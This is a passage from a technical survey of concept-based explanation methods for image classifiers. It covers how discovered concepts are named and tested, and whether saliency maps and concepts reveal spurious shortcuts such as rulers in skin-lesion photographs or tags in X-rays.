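Each of these methods returns lists of numbers. To name a concept, a person looks at the images or crops that activate it most and decides what they have in common. ICE helps by showing five images for each concept and highlighting the areas where the concept is strong.

A concept's name is a guess based on its top crops, the image crops where it responds most strongly. If these all show a ruler lying on pale skin, the concept could be the ruler, its tick marks or the pale skin. The concept may also respond weakly to other things that the top crops don't show.

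Naming units by hand is impractical when an autoencoder has more than 100,000 of them. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, the most common solution is to give a language model the samples that activate a unit and ask it for a shared theme. This saves labour, but the name is still a guess based on the same kind of evidence a person would use.

Klotz and colleagues found a way to check concept names without a user study. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of two vision models for a collection of bird photographs that people had already annotated with details such as breast colour and pattern. They looked for the units whose activity best matched each annotation. Groups of up to three units matched better than single units, as one would expect if autoencoders split concepts among units.

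A unit can match a label without detecting what the label describes. In the lesion photographs, a unit that responds to rulers would match the label "ragged border" quite well. The researchers therefore used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, for example changing a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and checked whether the matched units switched on or off in response. In TopK autoencoders trained on the bird photographs, matches to the annotations improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 units, but the units' response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Some of the better matches were therefore probably misleading. The researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

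### Do people find the concepts coherent?

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether people find ACE's concepts coherent by asking them to pick the odd one out of six images. Thirty participants answered 15 questions on ACE's concepts and 15 on hand-labelled concepts. They got 99 per cent right for ACE and 97 per cent for the hand-labelled concepts, where guessing would give 17 per cent. With scores this close to the maximum, the task can't distinguish a good method from a very good one. ACE keeps only the segments nearest each cluster's centre, which makes its examples unusually uniform.

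People recognised the concepts more consistently than they named them. Thirty participants were shown four segments of one concept and four random segments of the same class, and they correctly picked out the concept's segments 95.6 per cent of the time. They then described the concept in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", which would be quite different claims about what the network responds to.

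Fel, Picard and colleagues made the odd-one-out task harder by taking the intruder from another concept of the same class. With five crops to choose from, 36 machine-learning experts found the intruder 70 per cent of the time and 37 laypeople 61 per cent. With CRAFT's sub-concepts, the experts found it 75 per cent of the time and the laypeople 67 per cent, though only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant. When participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and its sub-concept, they thought the sub-concept suited it better about three quarters of the time. This is weaker evidence, because a narrower group of similar crops will usually look like a better fit.

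Zhang, Madumal and colleagues directly compared three methods of extracting concepts, each in three settings. They divided 157 participants into nine groups, one for each combination. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to match it to one of five concepts from the same class, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
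|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in every setting, but better than clustering only with Inception-v3. The clustering used ICE's grid positions instead of ACE's segments, so this wasn't a direct test of ACE. The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20 per cent, which probably made PCA look better than it was because its concepts were the hardest to match.

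The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. With the ResNet50 on ImageNet, the PCA and NMF groups were both 78 per cent confident, although the NMF group got twice as many answers right. Asking people whether they understand a concept therefore can't replace testing them.

A coherent concept may also play no part in the model's answer. Fel, Picard and colleagues came closer to testing this with an existing benchmark in which people study a model's answers and explanations, then predict its answers on new images. For a classifier of huskies and wolves, people predicted 94 per cent of its answers after seeing CRAFT's explanations, 82 per cent after seeing GradCAM's and 62 per cent with no explanation, averaged over three sessions. For a classifier of leaves, the figures were 86 per cent with CRAFT and 85 per cent with the best saliency map. For a classifier of two fox species,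 no method improved on having no explanation, and people predicted 52 per cent of answers with CRAFT, compared with 60 per cent with no explanation.

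## How is a discovered concept tested, and how far can the result be trusted?

Suppose concept discovery finds a ruler concept in the lesion classifier. This shows that the network's activations contain a pattern for rulers, but the malignant score may not depend on it. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a St Bernard with grass visible. A grass concept may be important for reconstructing the activations even if the network doesn't need grass to recognise the dog. As with pixels, a tester can check whether the score depends on a concept by deleting it and measuring how the score changes.

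### Erasing a concept from the picture

One way to delete a concept is to erase every image segment that belongs to it. Ghorbani and colleagues did this with the concepts ACE had found. They looked for the smallest set of concepts that lets the network predict the class (the "smallest sufficient concepts") and the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong (the "smallest destroying concepts"). These searches apply the insertion and deletion tests to concepts.

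Researchers tested concepts on 1,000 ImageNet validation images from the 100 classes they had analysed. They cut the images into segments and assigned each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. They then added or removed concepts in order of TCAV score, which is the share of a class's images for which nudging the activations towards the concept raises the class score. Adding the top five concepts recovered about 80 per cent of the original accuracy. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had previously got right.

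Erasing segments leaves gaps, so the altered images may be unlike those the network was trained on. Ghorbani and colleagues also removed concepts in random order, which leaves gaps too, but this comparison doesn't account for differences in concept size. A concept made of coarse segments, such as a whole basketball player, covers much more of the picture than a patch of fine texture. If the top-ranked concepts tend to be large, removing them will hurt the network's performance more than removing random ones, even if the network makes no special use of them.

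In a more persuasive experiment, they pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image, making 100 collages per class. The network classified more than 80 per cent of the collages correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40 per cent for over half of the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 per cent of the time (the paper gives 0.001 per cent, probably a slip). The collages look nothing like the training photographs, but arbitrary responses to strange images would rarely be correct. The concepts therefore seem to be enough to predict many classes, although the network may rely on other evidence when the whole object is visible.

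### Deleting a concept from the activations

CRAFT leaves the photograph alone and deletes the concept inside the network. It works on the weighted sum of concepts described in the previous section, in which each concept has a direction v and a weight, or coefficient, u. The test runs as follows:

1. Run the first part of the network on the image and record the activations a.
2. Find the coefficients u that best reconstruct a from the dictionary.
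3. Set the coefficient of the most important remaining concept to zero and rebuild the activations.
4. Run the rest of the network on the rebuilt activations and record the class score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no concepts remain.

In the test that Fel, Boutin and colleagues call C-Deletion, the tester sets the concepts' coefficients to zero one by one. In C-Insertion, all the coefficients start at zero and the tester restores them one by one. Neither test puts a black rectangle in the image, and the tester can delete concepts that have no outline, such as a skin tone.

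Fel, Picard and colleagues ran both tests on a ResNet50V2 with 100,000 ImageNet images, tracking the logit and repeating the tests with five random seeds. They ranked the concepts by TCAV and by Sobol indices (explained below). The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves in both tests, whether they factorised the activations with NMF, PCA or either of two other methods. This is good evidence about how to rank the concepts in a given dictionary, but weaker evidence that the dictionary contains the right concepts, because both rankings used the same ones.

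### How important is each concept?

Suppose the lesion classifier's last layer computes the malignant logit from three concepts. The table gives each concept's coefficient for one photograph and the effect of one unit of that concept on the logit.

| | Ruler | Ragged border | Even colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect per unit | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Contribution to the logit | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
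| Logit after deleting this concept alone | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The contributions add up to a logit of 4.5. The gradient of the logit with respect to a coefficient measures the effect per unit of that coefficient, so a ranking by gradient puts the ragged border first. But deleting the ruler lowers the logit by 3, and deleting the border by only 2. Deleting the concepts in the order ruler, border, colour gives an area of 1.08 under the logit curve, while deleting them in the gradient's order (border, ruler, colour) gives 1.42.

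The gradient correctly predicts the effect of adding a little more of each concept, but it does not measure how much of each is present. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, therefore multiply the gradient by the activation. They point out that an input can have large gradients for barely active features and almost no gradient for very active ones.

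TCAV loses even more information, because it only counts how often the gradient is positive. In the example, each concept's effect per unit is the same for every photograph. If the model's score is the logit, the ruler and the border therefore both have a TCAV score of 100 per cent, and the concept of even colour has a score of zero. TCAV doesn't show whether the ruler or the border matters more.

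Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The tester adds the concepts one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages over every possible order. In the example, each concept changes the logit by the same amount in every order, so the Shapley values are the contributions 3, 2 and −0.5. The method is more useful when concepts interact. If the score is 1 when two concepts are both present and 0 otherwise, the concept added second is credited with the full 1, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders.

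Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in the output is due to each concept. CRAFT multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network, and repeats this many times. The total Sobol index of concept i is:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all the random numbers except the one for i)] / Var(Y)

Y is the output. The numerator is the average variance that remains when only concept i can vary, so it includes any interactions between i and the other concepts. For a linear model, the index is the square of a concept's contribution divided by the sum of all the concepts' squared contributions. This gives 0.68 for the ruler, 0.30 for the border and 0.02 for even colour.

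Squaring removes the sign of a concept's contribution. If the coefficient for even colour were 2.5, its contribution would be −2.5 and the Sobol index would rank it above the ragged border, even though deleting even colour would raise the malignant logit. Sobol indices identify the concepts that affect the score, but explaining a high score also requires knowing the direction of each effect.

Many methods average a concept's importance over a whole class, which can hide how the network treated a particular image. Fel, Boutin and colleagues calculated importance separately for each image and found that peel texture was the most important concept in about 90 per cent of lemon pictures. But the network had misclassified a cathedral roof as a lemon because the roof was wedge-shaped. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40 per cent of the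 time.

### Which measures are provably best?

Fel, Boutin and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, four importance measures give the best possible C-Deletion and C-Insertion scores. The four measures are gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (deleting one concept at a time) and RISE, all applied to concept coefficients instead of pixels.

The proof applies to the penultimate layer, where the logit is a linear function of the activations:

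y = (u₁v₁ + … + u_k v_k) · w + b

Deleting concept i lowers the logit by uᵢ(vᵢ · w), whatever the tester has already deleted. The best order is therefore from the largest value of this quantity to the smallest, as with the pixels of a linear model, and all four measures produce this order. The paper's derivation gives Integrated Gradients half the correct values, but this doesn't change the ranking. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad reduce to vᵢ · w, which leaves out the coefficient uᵢ. VarGrad gives zero for every concept because the gradient is constant.

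The researchers stress that the result is "only true for the concepts in the penultimate layer". It also assumes that the tester tracks the logit and deletes concepts by setting their coefficients to zero. "Optimal" means the best order for the concepts in a given dictionary, so even a dictionary of meaningless directions would have an optimal order. Under these conditions, a good deletion score for one of the four measures follows from the algebra and is not further evidence for that measure.

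In tests of eight importance measures at several depths of a ResNet50, deletion and insertion scores generally improved towards the output. This makes the last layers attractive for testing. However, most of the processing needed to recognise a ruler happens in earlier layers, and a concept's exact contribution to the logit doesn't show how the network detected that concept.

### Activations that no photograph produces

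Deleting a concept can produce activations that no real photograph would. For example, if every lesion photograph activates a skin concept, setting that concept's coefficient to zero produces activations for a mole with no skin around it, and the later layers may respond arbitrarily. The same problem arises in pixel deletion, where the baseline values that replace deleted pixels can create an unrealistic image.

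NMF partly solves this problem because its coefficients are often zero for real images, which makes zero a natural way to represent a missing ruler. PCA coefficients can be positive or negative, so a zero may not mean that anything is absent.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured how far reconstructed activations lie from the nearest real ones. On a ResNet50, the distance was 0.29 for NMF and k-means and 0.36 for PCA. These reconstructions included all the concepts, so the distances don't measure how far the activations move from real ones when some concepts are deleted. A tester could repeat the measurement after each deletion. They could also replace a concept's coefficient with its average over other images and check whether the ranking changes.

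Unfamiliar activations matter less in the penultimate layer because the same linear formula applies to all of them. The choice between zero and the average still matters, though. If the skin concept has the same coefficient in every image, replacing that coefficient with its average changes nothing, while setting it to zero may change the logit a lot.

### What the dictionary leaves out

C-Deletion starts from reconstructed activations, so it leaves out anything the dictionary failed to capture. Suppose the malignant logit is 6 for the original activations and 4.5 for the reconstruction, and the three concepts fully explain the 4.5. The missing 1.5 could still come from an undiscovered shortcut. Testers should at least report the score before and after reconstruction. They could also subtract the concept from the original activations, which preserves what the dictionary missed.

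Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for how much a set of concepts leaves out. They measure how strongly each part of an image matches each concept, then train a small network to turn these measurements back into activations. The original network's remaining layers classify the result. The score is:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

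If the lesion classifier is 90 per cent accurate, guessing is 50 per cent accurate, and predictions from the concepts alone are 86 per cent accurate, completeness is (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 0.9.

A set of individually important concepts can still be incomplete. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, each of m concepts is present or absent with equal probability, and the model outputs 1 if an odd number are present. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can't do better than guessing the output, so completeness is zero until the last concept is added. They also propose ConceptSHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide the completeness score among the concepts.

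The score has two weaknesses as a measure of faithfulness. First, it compares accuracy on the true labels, but two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time can disagree on up to 20 per cent of images. Second, the small trained network can rely on correlations. If rulers nearly always lie beside ragged borders, the network can learn to produce ruler-like activations from the border concept, and a dictionary that had missed the ruler would look almost complete.

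In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) trained a new final classifier on 3,000 concepts discovered by NMF. The new classifier reached 79.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.9 per cent for the original network, and used an average of only 21 concepts per image. The concepts therefore retain most of the information needed for the task, but the new classifier may use them differently from the old one.

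### Concepts that occur together

Concept deletion can separate things that always occur together in photographs. In ACE's basketball example, nearly every training image contained a jersey. If the dictionary has separate concepts for the jersey and the ball, a tester can delete the jersey and keep the ball, even though few such photographs exist. However, the resulting combination of activations may never have occurred in training. Computing Sobol indices raises the same problem because it involves varying each concept independently of the others.

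Near-duplicate concepts can also distort the ranking by dividing one feature's contribution among them. Suppose the dictionary splits the ruler into three similar concepts, for its ticks, its numbers and its edge, and each contributes 1 to the malignant logit. The ragged border, which contributes 2, then ranks first, although the network relies more on the ruler, which contributes 3 in total. Shapley values don't fix this, because they also give each part of the ruler 1. The tester would have to notice that the three concepts belong together and delete them as a group.

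Graziani and colleagues start from directions at right angles to each other, which prevents overlap between them. But a network with more concepts than neurons can't give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others, so they add a clustering step that can split a direction into several concepts.

### Dictionaries that change between runs

An auditor might find a ruler concept, delete it and see the malignant score fall sharply, but a colleague who reruns the discovery method might not find that concept at all. Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured how often sparse autoencoders cause this problem. They scaled every concept direction to length 1, paired the concepts from two dictionaries to maximize their overall similarity, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, so that identical dictionaries score 1.

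In one study, researchers trained TopK autoencoders on the vision model DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. The average similarity between concepts from different runs was about 0.5, and changing 5 or 10 per cent of the data had a similar effect. The researchers suggest that, as a first approximation, half of the concepts stay the same and half are new. An average of 0.5 could also mean that every concept has rotated by 60 degrees, which would be worse for an auditor because no concept would have stayed the same. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close match in another run, where the best similarity was 0.58.

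Their remedy, the archetypal sparse autoencoder, requires every concept to be a weighted average of real activations:

D = WA, where each row of W contains no negative numbers and adds up to 1

A contains the activations and D contains the concepts. Geometrically, the concepts must lie inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains every point, so the autoencoder can no longer place a concept in an empty part of the space. In the reported results, this constraint makes the autoencoder about as stable as older methods such as NMF, and a relaxed version that lets concepts move slightly outside the hull reconstructs activations as well as ordinary autoencoders.

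Stable concepts can still be the wrong ones. In the earlier three-neuron example, the border had activations (2, 1, 0), the ruler (0, 1, 3), and a piece with both (2, 2, 3). If rulers appear only beside ragged borders, the data contain the activations for the border alone and for both together, but not for the ruler alone. The first number in any average of those two is 2, so the archetypal method can't produce the pure ruler concept. It may return "border with ruler" every time, and a small relaxation is unlikely to fix this.

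NMF doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary of concepts, and two different dictionaries can produce similar deletion curves. Fel, Picard and colleagues were reassured by the low variation between five runs of their deletion tests, but this doesn't show that the runs found the same concepts. Comparing the dictionaries directly would show whether they did.

### Dependence on the probe images

A discovery method can only find patterns that appear in its probe images. If those images come from a clinic that never uses rulers, the dictionary will have no ruler concept, but it may still reconstruct the images well. Deletion tests on the same images wouldn't reveal the missing concept.

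Fel, Boutin and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images per class and measured how much the concepts changed. On a ResNet50, the instability score was 0.08 for k-means, 0.14 for NMF and 0.38 for PCA, where lower is better. These subsets came from one collection, so the concepts could change more between hospitals. The researchers also warn that because PCA captures variation, it can miss something present in every image, such as the dog's head in pictures of dogs. PCA could likewise miss a ruler that appears in every malignant photograph if the tester analyses that class alone.

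Testers should include images the model misclassified and images from every site where it will be used. There may not be enough images of a rare disease, and Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that scarce data can make CRAFT's concepts less relevant.

### A real concept with the wrong name

A concept can pass a deletion test under the wrong name, because deleting a direction from the activations has the same effect whatever people call it. Graziani and colleagues found a direction in an Inception-v3 network that was important for the class "police van" and responded to both vehicle parts and dog paws. Someone who had seen only the vans could have named it "vehicle", deleted it, and taken the drop in the score as confirmation of the name. The researchers' clustering step split the direction into one concept for the police logo and another for dog fur.

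A tester can check a concept's name by editing the named feature in the image, as Klotz and colleagues did with birds. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the activations became considerably less similar to their saw-blade concept. When they removed an ostrich's head and neck, the two matching concepts were no longer among the five most similar to the activations. They present this as evidence that the concepts are faithful, but two examples can't establish that in general. The edits also show only what the concept detects. To show that the classifier uses a saw-blade concept to recognise chainsaws, the tester would have to delete the concept and measure the class score.

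### Do concepts help people predict the model?

In the prediction test described earlier, Fel, Picard and colleagues followed a procedure from Colin and colleagues (2021). In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers on seven new images without explanations. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation. The researchers used a practice session, a quiz and easy check questions to exclude people who hadn't understood the task or weren't paying attention.

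The utility score is participants' average accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had seen no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Two fox species |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without concept maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
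| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |

CRAFT's lead is large on the first task, which used a biased classifier. Comparing the first two rows suggests that participants did better when they were shown where a concept occurs in the image as well as what it looks like. On the leaves task, CRAFT's lead over SmoothGrad is too small to mean much with 32 participants in the CRAFT group.

Each kind of concept explanation was tested with a small group of 22 to 32 people. The paper lists participants only for these groups, so the results for saliency maps and for no explanation probably come from the 2021 study. Differences between the two sets of participants could explain some of the gaps in the results. For huskies and wolves, the paper reports 84 participants in total, but its three groups add up to 76.

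In this design, participants see no explanations during the test and have to apply a rule they learned earlier. This avoids the problem in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, where random highlights look nicer when the model is right. The rule could still rest on a feature that only accompanies the real cause. If ragged borders and rulers nearly always appear together, people who have learned to look for ragged borders will very accurately predict the outputs of a classifier that relies on rulers.

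A low score, such as CRAFT's on the fox task, is also hard to interpret, because the concepts may have been unfaithful, or correct but too subtle for people to recognise in new photographs after seeing 15 examples.

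## Can these tests reveal a model that relies on the wrong features?

Deletion and insertion tests measure how faithful a map is to the model, so on their own they can't distinguish a sound model from a faulty one. In the earlier example, the lesion classifier relied mainly on the ruler, and the map that ranked the ruler first had a deletion area of 0.29. Suppose a second classifier relies on the ragged border as much as the first relied on the ruler, and vice versa. A map that ranks the border first would have the same deletion curve and area, so it would get the same good score as the first map because both are faithful.

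The tests can still help an auditor find a faulty model, because they help to show which maps to believe. An explanation can be faithful or not, and plausible or not:

| Map | Example | Test scores | What it means for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | The model uses the mole, and the map highlights the mole | Good | The model looks at a sensible region in this image |
| Faithful but implausible | The model uses the ruler, and the map highlights the ruler | Good | The model may rely on a shortcut |
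| Plausible but unfaithful | The model uses the ruler, and the map highlights the mole | Poor | The map gives false reassurance |
| Neither | The model uses the mole, and the map highlights the ruler | Poor | The map raises a false alarm |

A map with poor scores should not count for or against the model, whatever it highlights. If the scores are good, the auditor can then ask whether the map makes sense. An implausible map that is known to be faithful is evidence against the model.

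That evidence covers only one image. *ExSum* (2022) notes that people who claim a model relies on a hospital's watermark mean that it is likely to do so in any image with a watermark. If rulers appear in one photograph in 50, an auditor who checks the maps for 20 random photographs has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no rulers.

### A shortcut that deletion misses

Even a photograph with a ruler may not reveal the problem. Suppose the malignant score is the larger of two signals:

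score = max(lesion signal, ruler signal)

| Photograph | Lesion signal | Ruler signal | Score | Score after deleting the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear melanoma with a ruler | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harmless mole with a ruler | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Harmless mole without a ruler | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Deleting the ruler from the melanoma photograph doesn't change the model's output, yet the ruler alone makes the model classify a harmless mole as malignant. The deletion and insertion tests don't reveal this reliance on the ruler. If the lesion and the ruler are the only two patches and an empty image scores 0, a map of the melanoma photograph that ranks the lesion first has a deletion area of 0.625 and an insertion area of 0.675. A map that ranks the ruler first has a deletion area of 0.675 and an insertion area of 0.625. Since a lower deletion area and a higher insertion area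 are better, the map that highlights the lesion does better on both tests, which is the correct result for that photograph.

The score is still 0.8 after the whole lesion has been deleted, so either something in the rest of the picture or the filler that replaced the lesion must be enough to produce it. An auditor who looks only at the area under the deletion curve will miss this.

A more direct check is to add the suspected shortcut to images that lack it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses this check to define a "spurious score". It starts with images that lack the signal and that the model doesn't assign to the class linked to it. The score is the fraction of these images that the model assigns to that class once the signal is added. In the example, adding a ruler would make the model reclassify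 every harmless mole, giving a score of 1. An image with a ruler on skin is also much closer to the training photographs than one with a black rectangle, but the auditor must already suspect the ruler to run this check.

### Confident answers from meaningless pixels

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) mentions a cancer classifier that did well on test data but based its decisions on rulers in the images. The paper's own experiments concern evidence that is harder to spot because people can't recognize anything in it.

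A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the class probability above a threshold when the average colour replaces every other pixel. To find these subsets in small CIFAR-10 pictures, the search repeatedly masked whichever pixel lowered the model's confidence least. For ImageNet photographs, it used gradients to choose many pixels to mask at a time.

On CIFAR-10, the networks needed on average less than 5 per cent of an image to be at least 99 per cent confident. A ResNet20 classified 92.5 per cent of the full test images correctly, and did as well with the best 5 per cent of the pixels in each. With a random 5 per cent it did no better than chance. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the sparse images averaged 19 per cent, compared with roughly 94 per cent for people on the full images. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for a model's high confidence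 in a class based on pixels that mean nothing to a person.

An Inception v3 network needed 9 per cent of the pixels in the average ImageNet photograph to be 90 per cent confident in its classification. These pixels often lay near the edges of the picture. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table behind it, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

An image with 95 per cent of its pixels missing is out-of-distribution, so the confident answers may be arbitrary. To test this, the researchers trained new networks on the sparse images alone. One of these, a ResNet20, reached 92.5 per cent accuracy on sparse test images, and the researchers concluded that the patterns in the remaining pixels are real signals in the dataset.

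This conclusion is probably too strong, because the positions of the chosen pixels may reveal the class, as the deletion masks did in Rong and colleagues' experiment. The positions of random pixels can't reveal the class, and a ResNet20 trained on a random 5 per cent of pixels reached 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Sparse pixels therefore carry a lot of information about the class, though perhaps less than the higher figure suggests.

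These results weaken sufficiency as a criterion for a good explanation. A map that ranked the chosen pixels first would do extremely well on an insertion test with the same baseline, because the network would regain its full confidence once 5 per cent of the image was restored. But, as with ACE's collages, the network may use other evidence when it is given the whole image. The sufficient pixels also aren't unique, because two search procedures found them in different parts of the CIFAR-10 images. One ResNet18 classified 94.8 per cent of its own sparse images correctly, but a second ResNet18 classified only 25.8 per cent of the same images correctly.

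Sufficiency is still useful for checking a specific shortcut, such as a ruler in the photograph. If the ruler alone produces a malignant score, the model is likely to give false positives. The test is less useful when a scatter of dots produces the score, because there is no obvious feature to remove from the training data or look for in new photographs.

Carter and colleagues also warn that methods which push maps to match human expectations could hide overinterpretation. Small sufficient subsets may be a warning sign. They found that misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the network was less confident about them, which would normally make the subsets larger.

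### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model has learned it, and check whether explanations reveal it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images in which every bird appeared against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified 97 per cent of backgrounds correctly when no animal was present, so it had learned to rely on the background. The researchers then compared its saliency maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. For 13 of the methods, the structural similarity was between 0.44 and 0.70, where 1 means identical.

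The other two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08. They scored 0.89 and 0.98 on a second comparison, in which the researchers weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background. That comparison is partly circular, because each method's own output is used to make the map it is scored against. Still, most of the maps did put weight on the background.

In a study with 54 participants, most noticed that the maps of a model that relied on the background highlighted unexpected regions, but some recommended the model anyway. Each participant acted as a quality tester for a company selling a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for the faulty one. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both models.

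The same lead researchers tried a harder problem in 2022. They trained networks to estimate the age of a child's bones from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. The planted shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if its spurious score was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every planted signal. These are their similarity scores for the hand X-rays and the tag:

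| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The faulty model's maps highlight the tag (top row), but the sound model's maps highlight it nearly as much. For dog breeds, the sound model's gradient map matched the tag better than the faulty model's did (0.76 against 0.71). An auditor therefore couldn't conclude from a highlighted tag that the model relied on it.

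The bottom row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no useful warning in this case. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two sound models would differ, and by the researchers' own rule of thumb, the scores for the first three methods indicate only weak similarity. But the conclusion is right, because even a perfectly faithful map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. The auditor needs to examine more varied images.

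None of the methods, including TCAV, reliably revealed the blurred background. TCAV did detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts explicitly, and it raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps.

Another 200 people then rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings:

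| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV's results rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, the explanations still had some effect, as the faulty model's median rating was 3 with each explanation and 4 with none. But a rating of 3 means undecided, and a hospital needs a clearer answer before it uses a model on patients.

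One possible reason is that the explanations contain the evidence but people can't see it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how much information explanations hold about a model's reliance on an unknown shortcut, and reports that they often hold a substantial amount in forms that people often can't perceive. If that is right, a program that compares explanations across many images might find shortcuts that a human auditor would miss.

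In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) obtained better results on chest X-rays, using methods that Adebayo and colleagues (2022) had not included. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart and added one of three artefacts to between 0 and 100 per cent of the positive images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanted strip covering the lower part of the image. The test images contained the artefact in the same proportion. As that proportion rose, measured performance improved to almost perfect, so an ordinary test on similar data would have favoured the worst models.

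The main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artefact's pixels that fall within the top 10 per cent of the map. It should be near 0 when the model ignores the artefact and rise as the model depends more on it. Guided Backprop scored about the same either way, so it didn't show whether the model relied on the artefact. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for regions of the image, was the best method for an ordinary network. It found the small tag very well but had trouble with the vertical lines, probably because a single region can cover a whole tag but not a long thin line.

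Attri-Net had the best overall balance. This classifier makes a map for each disease and bases its prediction on that map. Its developers also devised the measure, so other groups should repeat the comparison. The experiment included only images where adding or removing the artefact changed the prediction. This ensures that the model used the artefact, but it leaves out redundant cases, such as a tagged X-ray in which the heart is so large that the model would detect the enlargement without the tag.

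The later paper *Attri-Net* (2024) reports a confounder sensitivity of 0.747 for the planted tag on the model's overall map for an enlarged heart. After training that guided the model away from the tag, the figure fell to 0.002. Because Attri-Net's predictions depend on its maps, these figures are better evidence of what the model relies on than they would be for a separate saliency method. The most direct check would be to add the tag to clean X-rays and count how many predictions change.

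Some evidence also suggests that faithfulness tests can help an auditor choose an explanation method. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) ran its own faithfulness tests, called trend tests, on a model with a planted shortcut. A squared and smoothed version of Integrated Gradients did better on these tests than the ordinary version, and its maps also matched the known shortcut better. This doesn't show that ordinary deletion and insertion tests would be equally useful for choosing a method.

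Concept discovery may also help with unknown shortcuts. Graziani and colleagues use their discovered directions to flag the 10 per cent of training images whose coefficients fall outside the usual range, and a person then checks these for wrong labels and misleading features. This could find a single photograph with an odd artefact. It is less suited to a shortcut like the ruler, which isn't unusual because it appears in half of the malignant photographs.

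### Shortcuts in real X-ray classifiers

Planted shortcuts are usually easy to outline, but shortcuts in hospital data can be spread across the whole image, and confirming them takes other kinds of evidence. Some unplanted shortcuts are still easy for people to recognise. For example, Carter and colleagues cite work by Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) on networks that relied on source tags and artificial padding in photographs.

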